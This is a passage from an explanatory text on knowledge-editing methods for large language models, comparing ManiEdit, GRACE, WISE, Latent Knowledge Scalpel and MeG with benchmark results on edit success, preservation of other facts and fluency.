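It is less clear how well the model learned the texts. In the same experiment on Llama 3 8B, ManiEdit's answers to reworded questions scored 75.8 out of 100 for similarity in meaning to the target text, while AnyEdit's scored 11.4. But GRACE, which stores edits outside the weights, scored 70.1 even though it hardly generalises to new wordings. Much of ManiEdit's score could therefore come from writing fluently about the right subject. The gap between ManiEdit and GRACE is wider on a measure of shared wording, where they scored 35.6 and 25.4.

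### Storing edits outside the main weights

An editor can avoid accumulated damage to the original weights by not changing them. WISE keeps edits in a separate side memory. Latent Knowledge Scalpel (LKS) replaces part of an activation while the model runs:

1. A string-matching program checks whether the prompt contains the name of an edited subject, allowing for small spelling differences.
2. If it does, a small network generates a new vector for that name.
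3. The new vector replaces the original one at a middle layer, and the model continues as usual.
4. If no name matches, the original model runs unchanged.

The developers train the small network on sentences about each subject, with the target fact replaced. The training rewards the new answer under several wordings and penalises changes to other facts. For Llama 2 7B, the network takes up 64 megabytes however many edits it holds.

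Liu and colleagues compared LKS with other methods on zsRE, making all the edits at once. The table shows how often Llama 2 7B gave the intended answer, and how often its answers about other facts on the same subject stayed the same:

| Method | Intended answer, 1,000 edits | Intended answer, 10,000 edits | Other facts unchanged, 1,000 edits | Other facts unchanged, 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
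| MEMIT | 78.7% | 38.1% | 27.2% | 17.3% |
| AlphaEdit | 94.0% | 12.1% | 35.0% | 2.0% |
| WISE | 69.1% | 44.8% | 92.5% | 73.9% |
| LKS | 100% | 97.9% | 78.8% | 73.7% |

LKS also kept nearly all of the model's ability in mathematics, inference and sentiment analysis. MEMIT and AlphaEdit caused substantial losses in all three after thousands of edits. WISE preserved neighbouring facts well, but after 100 edits the fluency score fell from 5.36 to 2.60, which usually means repetitive text. This may help explain why WISE did so badly in the QAEdit tests when answers ran to their natural end.

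LKS still changes about a quarter of the answers about other facts on an edited subject, and after 10,000 edits to Mistral 7B it changed half of them. String matching also misses indirect references to a subject. A question about "the tower built for the 1962 World's Fair" would get the old answer because it doesn't contain the words "Space Needle". Because Liu and colleagues made all the edits together, their results don't show how well the network would learn new facts later.

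*Massive Editing for Large Language Models Based on Dynamic Weight Generation* (Wan, Lao and colleagues, 2025) introduces MeG, a method that adds one neuron to the model and uses a second network to generate that neuron's weights anew for each question. MeG recognises questions about edited facts with a small classifier instead of string matching. The classifier is trained to sort those questions into ten arbitrary groups. Its confidence tends to be high for questions like those it was trained on and low for others, and when it is low, the neuron's weights are set to zero. In tests of 1,024 to 10,000 edits, MeG's performance declined more slowly than that of the other methods tested, which included MEMIT.

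All of these systems suppress the old fact without erasing it, so an update is easy to reverse. For the same reason, they are unsuitable for removing private or dangerous information.
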